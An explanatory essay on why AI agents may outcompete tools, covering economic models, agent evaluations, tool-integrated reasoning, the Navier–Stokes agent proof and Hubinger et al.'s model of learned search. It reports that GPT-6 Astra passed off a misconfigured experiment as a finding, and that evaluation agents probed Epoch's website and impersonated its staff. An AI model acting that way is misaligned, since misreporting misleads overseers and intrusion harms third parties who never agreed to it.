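| Average wage | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| Income of computer owners | 0 | 0 | 2.55 |
| Total output | 0.69 | 0.87 | 3.26 |

A person who can solve nothing alone gets 85% of jobs done with the AI's help. If the AI can only advise, its time is free, and competition between firms pushes the person's wage up to 0.85. If the AI is autonomous, it could earn 0.85 by working alone. The person takes up half its time, so the firm has to cover half of that 0.85, and the wage drops to 0.43.

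An advisory AI competes with the most knowledgeable people as advisers, and in this case they earn less than they did before AI existed. With autonomous AI, each of them can supervise about 13 AI workers and solve the 15% of problems that the AI can't, which earns them 2. So the most knowledgeable prefer autonomous AI and the least knowledgeable prefer AI that only advises, and Ide and Talamàs prove that this holds generally in their model. A weak autonomous AI can leave the least knowledgeable worse off than no AI, because it competes with them for jobs and draws the best human solvers away to supervise machines.

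Total output is always higher with autonomous AI, because more of the computing power does useful work. In the worked example, AI that only gives advice uses less than a tenth of it. But almost all the extra output goes to the owners of the computers. In this setting, a government that banned autonomy would make its citizens poorer in total but most workers better off, unless it could instead allow autonomy, tax the owners and share out the proceeds.

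Advice alone raised output by about a quarter in this example, compared with 3% by 2045 in Sytsma's simulations. The gain is larger mainly because advice can help ordinary workers here, which Tool World rules out. Ide and Talamàs still reach the same ranking as Sytsma for a similar reason. Human time limits how much a tool can do, while an agent needs only a computer and something to work on. Their model is static, with a fixed amount of computing power and no research, so it cannot show how the gap between tools and agents would change over time.

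The paper finds some support for its model in early evidence. An AI assistant that suggested replies to customer-support staff helped less skilled workers much more than experienced ones. But after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, advertisements for entry-level office jobs fell while those for executives rose, as the model predicts for a weak AI that works alone. Interest rates and other changes in the economy may also have affected hiring in those years.

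### What companies and consumers are buying

Hadfield and Koh (2025) note in *An Economy of AI Agents* that the AI industry widely called 2025 "the year of agents". OpenAI released its first agent, Operator, that January. It uses a web browser as a person would, by typing, clicking and scrolling. Codex, which followed in May, carries out complex, multi-step software tasks.

Businesses use agents too. Ide and Talamàs cite the financial technology company Klarna, which used OpenAI's models to automate the work of more than 700 customer-service staff, and Agentforce, a Salesforce product that finds likely customers, contacts them and books meetings for the sales team. In *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, Emberson estimates the growth in OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents by valuing it at the prices outside customers pay. OpenAI earns no revenue from this use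 because it is supplying its own staff, who also have unusually early access, the skill to use agents well and probably little reason to economise. Still, nobody makes them use agents instead of asking a chatbot for advice and typing the code themselves.

AI companies are also spending heavily on hardware. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI, reports in *Our latest work* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. This spending reflects what Anthropic expects customers to pay for, and the company could be wrong.

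The capacity to run agents has grown even faster than the number of chips. An agent's record of what it has read and done gets longer as it works, so running agents takes a lot of memory as well as fast arithmetic, and newer chips are better at this. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, calculated that the world's capacity to run agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

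In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) estimated how many AI workers new hardware could support. The number of workers was the quantity that mattered most in Sytsma's simulations. They started from projected shipments of the high-speed memory that limits chip production, calculated how many processors that memory would allow, and multiplied by the number of agents each processor could run. The hardware produced over two years could support tens to hundreds of millions of agents using the most capable models. With cheaper models, the upper estimate is nearly 2 billion, as Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief*. Delays in building data centres could slow this growth. Sytsma also assumed that each agent matches a human worker, which might not be true of the agents in these estimates.

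There may not be enough work for so many agents. In an extension of their model, Ide and Talamàs let computing power outgrow the supply of jobs, and everyone less knowledgeable than the AI became unemployed. So far, however, Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, found that demand for tokens, the fragments of text that language models read and write, appeared to be growing much faster than supply. Token counts exaggerate the growth in useful work, because an agent that plans, makes mistakes and tries again can use far more tokens than a chatbot answering the same question.

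### How agents do at real work

Rising use would be weak evidence for autonomy if the agents' work still needed thorough checking. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested this on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. The AI had to gather the context and use the software that an employee would, and the researchers graded the results against the standards they apply to human work. A score of 100% meant that Epoch could hand over the task.

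In October, the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. But Epoch would have rejected every one of those pieces, or sent it back for revision, if a person had submitted it, so the score does not mean that the models had automated 65% of the work. The requirements they met may also have been the easier ones. In research, for example, they could suggest promising directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that someone could run. They did better on well-defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that called for judgement. When Epoch gave Fable 5.1 many examples of its graphic style, the model still produced a cluttered chart where a human designer drew a simple one.

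One mistake shows why checking an agent's work takes time. In a pilot experiment on other AI models, GPT-6 Astra set their token limit too low, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then presented the failures as an important finding about what the models could do. A reviewer who read only the conclusion would have been misled, and would have had to look at how the agent set up the experiment to find the error.

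A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported results for six models, including the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. None met Epoch's employee standard, although those two led its index of standard benchmarks. Hong and colleagues had already suggested why benchmarks can make a model look better than it is. Many include only tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models for the benchmark.

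The results come from one organisation with demanding standards, and its work is harder to judge than a lot of office work. They could also soon be out of date. Epoch has already dropped one task from the test, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually got it right at the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. Hong and colleagues point out that a small improvement in quality can have a large economic effect when it makes the output good enough that people stop redoing the task.

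An agent can be worth paying for well before that. Suppose an analysis takes an employee five hours. An agent can draft it, but the draft takes an hour to check, and one draft in three is so bad that the employee has to start again. On average, staff spend one hour checking and a third of five hours redoing the work, or about 2 hours 40 minutes in total. This saves nearly half the employee's time. The saving depends on someone checking each draft, so firms could spend heavily on agents even if none of them met an employee's standard. It also depends on the reviewer being able to find the errors within the hour, and the mistaken token limit might have taken longer to find.

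The price of the AI matters too. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, introduced a benchmark of 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, law and finance. They left out government and real estate, arguing that the best models' benefits are concentrated in a few areas, and wrote that many tasks already "can't justify paying for Fable 5.2". Cheaper models can do some of those tasks, but for others a firm might be better off with a tool or no AI.

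### Why the benefits may not show up in profits

Stewart reported in October 2026 that near-daily use of AI had more than doubled. But Hong and colleagues observe that AI's economic impact seems to be growing more slowly than its benchmark scores. Usage figures also don't isolate the value of autonomy, because someone who asks a chatbot to summarise a report every day counts the same as someone who hands whole jobs to an agent.

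Agents have had a smaller effect on the economy so far than the reported time savings would suggest. This may be because businesses take time to reorganise around a new technology, or because staff spend the hours they save on things that bring in no revenue. Epoch's tests suggest a simpler explanation, that much of agents' work still isn't good enough to use without correction.

Competition could keep companies' profits flat even if agents worked perfectly. If one law firm halves its cost of producing a contract, it earns more until its rivals do the same, and then clients get cheaper contracts. In Ide and Talamàs's model, competition reduces firms' profits to zero with or without AI, although output rises a great deal. Flat profits would therefore be poor evidence that agents produce little of value. Firms might also have to adopt agents just to keep up, in which case the spread of agents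 would reflect pressure from competitors more than the returns to each firm.

### Gains for the buyer, costs for others

A buyer decides whether to use an agent by weighing their own costs and benefits, but other people may bear some of the consequences. Hadfield and Koh survey several ways this could happen. In experiments where pricing algorithms compete repeatedly, independent algorithms have learned to keep prices above the competitive level. One suggested reason is that they explore too little. An algorithm that does badly after a price cut may stop trying them, and if its rivals stop too, prices stay high. There is also real-world evidence from German petrol stations that adopted pricing algorithms in 2017. The sellers gain at drivers' expense. This doesn't require full autonomy, since a manager who always charged what the software recommended would produce the same prices.

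Shopping agents could distort prices in another way. Agents don't know their users' tastes perfectly, so they will sometimes buy the wrong thing. These errors cancel out if they are independent and each shopper is a small part of the market. But if millions of people use the same agent and it favours one marketplace, or a seller learns how to manipulate it, prices will partly reflect the agent's bias instead of what people want. People who do their own shopping would face those prices too.

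Negotiation has a similar problem. People often do better by sending a representative who is less eager for a deal than they are, and they could make AI representatives as stubborn as they like. If everyone does this, deals that would have benefited both sides fall through. Hadfield and Koh warn of a race to the bottom.

Some side effects benefit people who don't use agents. An agent can compare far more sellers than a person would have the patience for, which pushes sellers to compete harder and lowers prices for other shoppers too. But easier search has limits, even for the agent's user. Hadfield and Koh describe a model of matching, as in dating, where an AI "clone" searches an unlimited pool of other clones on its user's behalf. When enough different qualities matter, small errors in how the clones represent people add up, and a person does better by meeting just two candidates face to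 face.

Agents can also cause problems for people who never agreed to what they do. In October 2026, agents in another organisation's safety evaluation probed Epoch AI's website for weaknesses and impersonated its staff, according to an incident report Epoch published the following month. The agents obtained no private data, but Epoch had to deal with the intrusion.

The largest possible loss is a catastrophe, which Sytsma's model excludes. Assuming that the agents are safe, Sytsma estimates that reaching takeoff a year earlier would be worth a median of about 60% of a year's GDP. The first company to get there might keep part of that value. If hurrying made the agents less safe, everyone would bear the added risk, including people who chose to use only tools.

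## Does the freedom to act also improve thinking?

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that an agent would think better than a tool. A system that can choose its data, its questions, its software and how long to compute should learn faster and draw better conclusions than one that can't. If so, even a company that wanted only good advice would have a reason to build an agent, apart from any work the agent might save.

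Branwen uses "action" broadly, to include a system's choices about its own workings, and sorts these choices into levels. The innermost level covers choices within a single computation, such as which parts of the input to concentrate on, whether to look something up and when to stop. A chatbot that pauses halfway through a maths problem to run a short program is acting at this level. Levels further out cover how to design a network and how to train it, including how much to adjust it after each error. AI agents now do a little design and training work. In OpenAI's Parameter Golf contest, the standout entries used new techniques for training and compressing networks. According to tokenfeed, agents suggested some of these techniques, though it became hard to tell who deserved credit for what.

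A system can also choose its data. A classifier trained on 99 photos of dogs and one of a cat needs more cat photos, and would learn faster if it could request them. The agents behind the 2026 review of human-AI teams made a similar choice when they picked which papers to read, although they were collecting results, not training a network. Finally, a system can act on the world outside it and learn from what happens. OpenAI's Codex, for example, can run the code it has written, read the error message and try something else.

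### Choosing the next question

A plumbing problem shows how much a system can gain by choosing each question based on earlier answers. Suppose a pipe has 1,024 sections in a row and one is blocked. A plumber can open the pipe at any of the 1,023 joints. If water comes out, the blockage is further along, and if not, it is further back.

A plumber looking for the blockage in a pipe of 1,024 sections can start at the middle joint, which rules out 512 sections. The next test, in the middle of the remaining half, rules out 256 more. Each test halves the number of sections left, so ten tests always find the blockage. But a plumber who had to list all the tests beforehand would need to include all 1,023 joints, because leaving one out would leave no way to tell apart the sections on either side of it.

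The gap is this large only because each test is so limited. If the plumber could ask any yes-or-no question, ten questions chosen in advance would be enough, because they could number the sections in binary and ask for each of the ten digits of the right section's number. Testing a single joint can't reveal the third digit, though, and many real tests have the same limit. A trial of one dose shows only whether that dose is too high, and a label on one photo shows only which side of a boundary that photo falls on.

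Branwen cites theoretical results that show the same pattern in machine learning. In a simple case, a system that learns a boundary from random examples needs about 1/*ε* of them to get its error down to *ε*, while a system that picks its own examples needs about log(1/*ε*). To cut the error from 1% to 0.1%, the first system needs ten times as many examples, while the second needs only three or four additional ones.

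Adaptive questioning also has drawbacks. The ten tests have to happen one after another, while a large enough crew could open all 1,023 joints at once. One misread result also sends the search into the wrong half of the pipe, whereas a misreading would stand out if all 1,023 joints were checked.

Adaptive questioning doesn't require much autonomy either. A tool could display "open joint 512" and wait for the plumber to report back, which is manageable for ten checks. But a person can't approve each of a million database queries, so at that scale the argument about intelligence becomes the earlier argument about the cost of human time.

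### Can extra options make a system worse?

Branwen also offers a general proof that agents are at least as good as tools. An agent can always choose only to answer questions, in which case it behaves exactly like a tool. It can therefore always match a tool, and it can do better when acting helps.

The proof is valid for an ideal agent that knows which situation it is in. A real agent has to find out, so Branwen adds the conditions that it has enough data to learn when to stop acting and a long enough horizon to make up for what it loses by exploring. Suppose a system could spend 20 minutes testing an unfamiliar method that has a one-in-ten chance of saving five minutes on every later task. The test saves an average of half a minute per task, so it is worthwhile only if more than 40 tasks remain. Crashing a program on a test machine wastes only a few seconds, but some experiments are too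 dangerous at any horizon, such as a change to a patient's medicine that could kill them.

The proof also compares two systems that are otherwise equal, but two systems that cost the same to build may differ in other ways. Branwen accepts that learning to make all these choices uses up data and can take much more computation, but expects agents to do better eventually, as hardware and datasets grow. A developer with a fixed budget might still get a better adviser by spending all of it on prediction.

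Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, give a formal version of the proof for language models that can run code. They compare the solutions that a model can produce with and without the code, counting only those above some minimum probability. The model with code can ignore it, so it can still write anything that the text-only model can. For the other half of the proof, they imagine a problem whose solution includes the output of a black box, a string of *m* random-looking bits. The model with code can query the box. The text-only model has to guess, so its probability of writing the correct solution *y* is

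$$q(y) = p(y) \cdot 2^{-m}$$

where *p*(*y*) is the probability for the model with code. With 20 bits, the guess succeeds about once in a million tries. Code also saves space. A program that checks ten million numbers takes a few dozen tokens to write, but a model that checked them in prose would run out of room.

The first half of this proof has a gap that corresponds to Branwen's condition about learning when not to act. Lin and Xu show that solutions without code remain possible for a model that can run code, but not that they remain as likely. A model that usually runs code may rarely produce the short argument that would have worked.

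### What running code adds

Lin and Xu's experiments suggest that this loss is real but small. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B, a fairly small language model, on 10,000 maths problems with a Python interpreter available. They compared it with the original model, which had only text, on two years of AIME, a US school competition, and on 512 very hard problems from the Omni-MATH collection. The table gives the share of problems each model solved with one attempt and with 256.

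| | Text only, 1 attempt | With Python, 1 attempt | Text only, 256 attempts | With Python, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 63% | 78% | 90% | 97% |
| AIME 2025 | 52% | 68% | 87% | 97% |
| Omni-MATH | 36% | 51% | 68% | 82% |

On Omni-MATH, the model with Python solved about 79 problems (15.4% of the set) that the original never solved in 256 attempts, and failed on about nine (1.8%) that the original did solve. Some of those nine failures may be bad luck, since sampling is random. The model with Python also scored about nine points higher on the most abstract problems, where there is little to calculate. On these, it sometimes used code to test a guess before trying to prove it.

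These figures overstate what Python contributed, because the model with Python had also received extra training. Lin and Xu trained a text-only version in the same way, but the comparisons in the table use the original model.

Acting more often did not help further. When Lin and Xu changed the training to reward earlier use of code, the model went from 1.3 to 3.3 rounds of code per problem, but its accuracy on AIME 2025 stayed the same. Faulty calls can do harm because their error messages stay in the text the model reasons from. *PruneTIR* (2026) describes a way to remove these calls while the model is working, without retraining it.

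### Learning from one's own mistakes

An older experiment on video games tests more cleanly whether acting improves learning. Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained pairs of identically built networks on Atari games. In each pair, one network played, and both learned from the record of its play, using the same examples in the same order. The passive network generally failed to learn games that the active one learned. On average, the two ended up ranking different moves highest in more than three-quarters of situations.

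The likely cause is that a competent player seldom makes bad moves, so the record contains little about them. The passive network can come to overrate a bad move, and it can't correct the error by trying the move itself. When Ostrovski and colleagues let the network generate 10% to 20% of its training data, the gap shrank substantially, and at half the gap disappeared. They also copied a trained player and trained the copy further on the original's play. In all but the easiest games, the copy soon got worse.

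Branwen predicted this kind of failure. Human experts avoid the worst mistakes, so a system that learns only from experts may not know how to respond to those mistakes. For example, programs trained on human Go games could have serious trouble with strategies too bad for any person to play.

However, the Atari result supports a narrower claim than Branwen's. In one variant, the passive network predicted the results of the player's usual moves well but made errors on unusual ones, and those errors ruined its play. So it could learn to predict what normally happens without acting, but it had to act to learn to play well. A tool would be similarly unreliable if its user asked about a move that hardly anyone had tried. Larger and more varied records reduced the problem, and language models learn from far more varied data than a single player's games.

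### Does prediction do most of the work?

The computer scientist Boaz Barak drew the opposite conclusion from the success of language models. He accepted that people would build agents and find them useful, but argued that a language model gets most of its intelligence from *pretraining*, in which it learns to predict the next fragment of text in a huge, fixed collection. Because the right answer is already in the text, the model can learn from trillions of fragments. It could not learn from so many if it had to act and wait for a reward each time. Barak compared the pretrained model to a forklift, and the later training that turns it into a chatbot to a light attachment. He estimated that pretraining took 99.9% of the computation behind GPT-3.5.

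OpenAI's chief scientist still holds a similar view. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, describes other methods as mostly "harnessing" the intelligence that comes from training a predictor. But the data published with that essay, on how well 13 OpenAI models predicted unseen code after pretraining alone, show how much those other methods have come to matter. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differed little on this measure. It concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from later training and the shift to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. GPT-4o and o3, for example, were about equally good at prediction, but Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives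 their capability scores as 127 and 149 and credits reinforcement learning with much of the difference.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the prediction error of OpenAI's models had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the acceleration comes from how OpenAI measured the error, and OpenAI concedes that it used only a small sample of code. If the acceleration is real, the period when reinforcement learning drove nearly all the progress may have been an exception.

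Among models with public weights, progress is split more evenly between better prediction and other improvements. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* compared 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models that predicted equally well after pretraining, capability scores rose by 6.9 points a year, against 13.3 for the best open models overall. So about half the progress (35% to 75%, given the margin of error) came from something other than better prediction. That share includes every improvement made after pretraining, not only reinforcement learning, and it may differ at the leading companies.

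Researchers also disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches a model anything new. Lin and Xu summarise work suggesting that, with text alone, it mostly makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already produce occasionally. In some experiments, the pretrained model even overtook the one trained with reinforcement learning when both had enough attempts. Raising a solution's chances from one in ten thousand to one in two is very valuable to a user, but the ability would still have come from prediction, as Barak argued. In Lin and Xu's own experiments, the model with Python stayed ahead up to 256 attempts, so access to code seems to have added abilities that the original model lacked.

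Reinforcement learning shows that Branwen's argument is partly right, because it lets a model learn from its own attempts, which the passive Atari network could not do. But the model needs the freedom to act only during training. A company can train a model on millions of its own attempts at maths problems, then sell it as a tool that only answers questions.

### The Navier–Stokes proof

In September 2026, a team of AI agents at OpenAI solved one of the most famous problems in mathematics. They proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down, with a fluid's speed growing without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that about 10,000 agents ran at once, all using an unreleased model stronger than GPT-6 Astra. The agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and send messages to others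 in their group. They found the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started, having exchanged 2.7 million messages and written about 130 billion tokens, or roughly 13 million per agent. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to turn the proof into a form that a computer could check.

People made several important choices during the work. OpenAI's staff assigned different versions of the problem to different groups of agents. When nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, the staff moved agents from other problems and gave them that solution. They also used Codex to pass the best ideas between groups, and switched the agents to a better version of the model partway through. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes the agents as autonomous but working under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians.

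The agents also built on earlier human work, using an approach that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa developed, Scientific American reports. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who had been working on the problem with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, alleges that OpenAI adopted their method after hearing about their progress. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw the pair's unpublished work.

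Mathematics nearly meets the conditions of the superset proof. A failed attempt wastes computing time but breaks nothing, and a computer can check a finished proof. But OpenAI's executives put the cost of exploration in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The programmer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on all the problems it tried would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices. At that rate, the Navier–Stokes share comes to about $6.5 million, more than most mathematicians could afford.

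We don't know how much the agents' freedom to act contributed, because OpenAI reported no comparable run without it. The stronger model, the enormous number of attempts and the staff's guidance could each account for much of the success. A fair comparison would give the same model another 130 billion tokens and the same hints, but not let it run code, use the internet or send messages, and then check any proofs it wrote.

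## When does it pay to work out an action on the spot?

OpenAI's agents wrote about 130 billion tokens to find a proof that needs to be found only once. Preparing that answer in advance would have taken similar work. A thermostat is at the other extreme. The same two conditions, too cold and warm enough, recur thousands of times a year, so its makers fix both responses once and the device computes almost nothing. Between these extremes, a designer has to decide how much effort to put into training a system and how much to leave until it acts.

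### A model of the choice

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) modelled this choice while studying when training would produce a network that itself searches for good actions. They measured effort in bits of optimisation. Each bit halves the number of options left, so ten bits single out one option in 1,024, just as ten tests found the plumber's blocked section of pipe.

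Suppose an environment contains *N* situations, and each calls for a completely different response. Training supplies *P* bits of effort in total. Part of this can go into building a search that the system runs whenever it acts. Building a search that contributes *x* bits each time uses up *f*(*x*) bits of training effort. The remaining *P* − *f*(*x*) bits go into tuning built-in responses, and training has to spread them over all *N* situations. The search, by contrast, works only on the situation at hand, so it contributes its full *x* bits every time. The total effort behind each action is

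$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

Making the search one bit stronger adds one bit in every situation, but takes effort away from tuning. The gain and the loss balance at the best *x*, where the next bit of search takes *N* bits of training. Suppose that *P* is 1,000 and *f*(*x*) is *x*², so that doubling the strength of the search takes four times as much. The next bit then takes 2*x*, and the best *x* is *N*/2. However, the search can't use more than the budget of 1,000, so *x* can't exceed the square root of 1,000, or about 31.6.

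| Situations (*N*) | Best *x* | Built-in bits per situation | Total per situation | Total without search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 999.75 | 1,000.25 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 5 | 97.5 | 102.5 | 100 |
| 50 | 25 | 7.5 | 32.5 | 20 |
| 100 | 31.6 | 0 | 31.6 | 10 |

Search is almost worthless when there is only one situation. With a hundred, tuning gives each situation only 10 bits, while a search built with the same budget gives 31.6 bits in every one. Once there are more than about 63 situations, it is best to put the whole budget into search. The totals fall as *N* rises, so variety makes the task harder for both methods, but it hurts built-in behaviour much more.

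The gradual shift from tuning to search comes from the rising cost of a stronger search. If every bit of search costs the same amount *c*, the total becomes

$$\frac{P}{N} + x\left(1 - \frac{c}{N}\right)$$

The bracket is negative when *N* is below *c* and positive when *N* is above it, so the best system puts its whole budget into tuning until *N* reaches *c*, and into search after that. If *c* is 20, putting the whole budget into search gives each situation 50 bits. Tuning does better with 10 situations, where each gets 100 bits, but worse with 100 situations, where each gets only 10. The two methods tie at 20 situations.

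A search algorithm might also contribute nothing until most of it is in place. That could make it hard for training to find, because training usually improves a network by many small adjustments. Hubinger and colleagues call this the problem of reachability. The model can represent it as a fixed number of bits needed before search starts to help. If the first 500 bits only lay the groundwork and each bit of search then takes 20 more, the largest search that fits the budget is worth 25 bits, and the switch to search comes at 40 situations instead of 20.

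### What the model leaves out

This model limits how much computation the system has available but otherwise ignores the resources used to run the search. In practice, search can be the main use of resources. A search worth 31.6 bits has to single out one option from about 3.3 billion. This takes 32 tests if each one rules out half the options, but billions for every action if the system has to try them one at a time. Suppose the resources used to run the search cancel half of its benefit. In the example with *f*(*x*) = *x*², the best *x* then drops from *N*/2 to *N*/4, and search takes the whole budget only beyond about 126 situations.

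The model also assumes that situations have nothing in common. A car that brakes for a fallen tree should also brake for a cow or a stopped lorry, so one built-in response covers all three. If a hundred situations fall into ten kinds that each need only one response, *N* is effectively 10 and the best *x* falls from 31.6 to 5. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of *N* is vague, because the same environment can look uniform in its broad features and endlessly varied in its details.

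This omission matters a lot for neural networks, whose main attraction is that what they learn carries over to new cases. An experiment on the board game Hex gives some idea of how much. In Hex, two players take turns placing pieces on a grid of hexagonal cells, and each tries to connect two opposite sides. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) found that perfect play needed about seven times as much training each time the board grew by one row and one column. The number of possible arrangements grew far faster. Going from an 8×8 to a 9×9 board adds 17 cells, each of which can be black, white or empty, so it multiplies the number of arrangements by about 129 million. The networks always played with the help of a small search.

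Finally, the model treats all situations as equally important. If one of the hundred situations makes up 90% of what a system encounters, it makes sense to tune a response for that one and use the search for the other 99.

### Answers that come up again

A system that works out an answer once can keep it. Suppose that a courier firm's software spends 10p of computing on planning a route between two depots. Checking and storing the route costs 90p, and looking it up later costs 1p. After eleven trips, planning afresh each time has cost 110p. Storing the route has also cost 110p, made up of 10p for the first plan, 90p for storage and 10p for ten look-ups. From the twelfth trip on, the stored route is cheaper. In general, the break-even number of uses is

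$$m = 1 + \frac{s}{d - l}$$

where *d* is the cost of deliberating, *l* the cost of a look-up and *s* the cost of storage. If roadworks make a typical route obsolete after eight trips, the firm should never store one.

The firm can wait until a route is needed before paying to store it, but a designer who fixes behaviour in advance has to guess which routes will be needed. With 1,000 depots there are 499,500 possible pairs, and preparing a route for every pair at £1 each would cost £499,500, even if the vans used only a few hundred.

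For language models, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sets out a similar sum. The total computing bill is the cost of training, *T*, plus the number of queries, *Q*, times the runtime computation per query, *t*. The guide approximates the model's accuracy as

$$1 - e^{-a\,T^{\alpha}\,t^{\beta}}$$

where *a*, *α* and *β* are constants that describe how useful each kind of computation is. If *T* + *Qt* is fixed, accuracy is highest when training gets a share *α*/(*α* + *β*) of the total. That share doesn't depend on the number of queries, but the amount of thought each query gets does. With equal exponents and a budget of 1,000 units, half goes on training. Ten queries would then get 50 units each, while a thousand would get half a unit each. The guide accordingly favours runtime computation for rare questions with high stakes.

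*Q* is the number of questions, and Hubinger's *N* is the number of different kinds of situation. A higher *Q* favours training because it means more repetition, while a higher *N* favours search because it means more variety. A popular chatbot has both, since many users ask for the capital of France and many others ask about a bug that exists only in their own code.

### Short programs and fast programs

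The training method can also matter, because some methods favour short programs and others favour fast ones. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the first kind with a maze. A system could memorise the route as a list of turns, which gets longer as the maze gets bigger, or it could contain a program that tries each passage and backs out of dead ends, which stays the same length for a maze of any size. For a big enough maze, the program is shorter than the list. Training that favours short programs might therefore produce a system that can solve every maze, even if it only ever saw one.

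A penalty on time has the opposite effect. The general program wastes steps in dead ends every time it runs, while the list leads straight to the exit. Taking points off for slow answers therefore favours exploring during training and storing the result. Hubinger and colleagues speculate that, for any problem, neither the smallest circuit of logic gates nor the one that finishes in the fewest steps contains a search.

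Real training methods apply both pressures. Neural networks tend to learn simple functions, and engineers often add a penalty on large weights (the numbers that training adjusts), both of which favour compact solutions. This pressure may be stronger in evolution, which can shape a brain only through DNA, whereas deep learning sets each weight directly. But a standard network does a fixed amount of computation before it gives an output, which works like a strict deadline. The deadline is less strict if the system can save intermediate results and return to them. A language model does this when it writes out its reasoning, because each new word can build on the ones before.

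Search shortens a program only if the task has a pattern to exploit. If somebody labels pictures at random, a network can only memorise the labels. A very simple game such as tic-tac-toe doesn't need search, because a few rules give perfect play and the program is already short and fast.

A system that searches for actions on the spot can still save work by using simpler aims stored in advance. Humans evolved under selection for having descendants, but they feel hunger and pain rather than a wish to spread their genes. Hubinger and colleagues point out that without such feelings, a child would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly reduces the chance of reproducing twenty years later. A fixed dislike of pain makes that calculation unnecessary, so the child can put more thought into avoiding the injury. This works only while the stored aim, such as avoiding pain, reliably serves the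 original one.

### Board games with and without search

Board games allow a fairly direct comparison of the two methods, because a program can often play with or without its search. Hubinger and colleagues argued that training alone does not scale to Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess), because these games branch into far too many positions. The best programs for them use a *tree search*, which follows possible sequences of moves and replies to see where they lead.

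Jones measured how far training and runtime computation can substitute for each other. He trained about 200 networks to play Hex, saving copies along the way. The copies then played on a 9×9 board, with searches of between 1 and 512 positions. With ten times as much training, a program could play equally well using about a fifteenth of the runtime computation, until its search was down to a single position. At that rate, a program that cut its runtime computation by a factor of 512 would need about 200 times as much training to play equally well.

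Whether it is worth training more to search less depends on how many moves the program will play. Suppose the original training used a million times as much computation as one move. Training ten times as much would use extra computation equal to nine million moves, and would save 14/15 of the computation on each move after that. The extra training would therefore save computation overall after about 9.6 million moves. Jones had expected that improving play would take much less computation at runtime than in training, and was surprised that one could so easily replace the other. Jones's eventual explanation, which matches Hubinger's model, is that a search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve play in all of them.

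Chess engines also show the effect of better training. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) introduced AlphaZero, which learned by playing against itself. AlphaZero examined 80,000 positions a second against 70 million for Stockfish, then a leading engine, and beat it without losing a game. Its network evaluated positions and moves well enough to make up for examining almost 900 times fewer positions a second.

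AlphaZero still needed some search. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, ran a tournament that included AlphaZero and a similar open-source engine, Leela Chess Zero, each in three forms. The first played the move its network suggested. The second used the network to judge the position after each legal move and chose the move that led to the best one. The third searched for 400 steps. The table gives their Elo ratings, a scale on which a player rated 400 higher should score about ten points for every one the opponent scores.

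| | Network's suggested move | Looking one move ahead | Search of 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |

Looking one move ahead, a minimal form of deliberation, added 215 points for AlphaZero and 126 for Leela. The full search added another 440 to 480, enough to score about 93% against the version that looked one move ahead. But the moves Leela suggested without deliberation were better than those AlphaZero chose by looking one move ahead, so a good enough habit can beat a little deliberation that builds on a worse habit.

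Ruoss and colleagues also trained a network to play without a tree search. They had Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position from 10 million human games, then trained a network with 270 million weights to predict the resulting 15 billion estimates. The network played by comparing its predictions for the legal moves. It solved 95.4% of a set of chess puzzles, and only 1.3% of the starting positions had appeared in training, so it can't have relied on memory. In the tournament it reached a rating of 2299, against 2711 for the version of Stockfish that produced its training estimates. The network could do most of what the search did, but with that rating gap it would still lose more than 90% of the points in a match between them.

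The network is better known for another rating, 2895, from fast online games against people. Ruoss and colleagues called this grandmaster level, but Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, prefer "master". They object that online ratings run well above those from ordinary tournaments, and that nobody has tested these networks in slow games.

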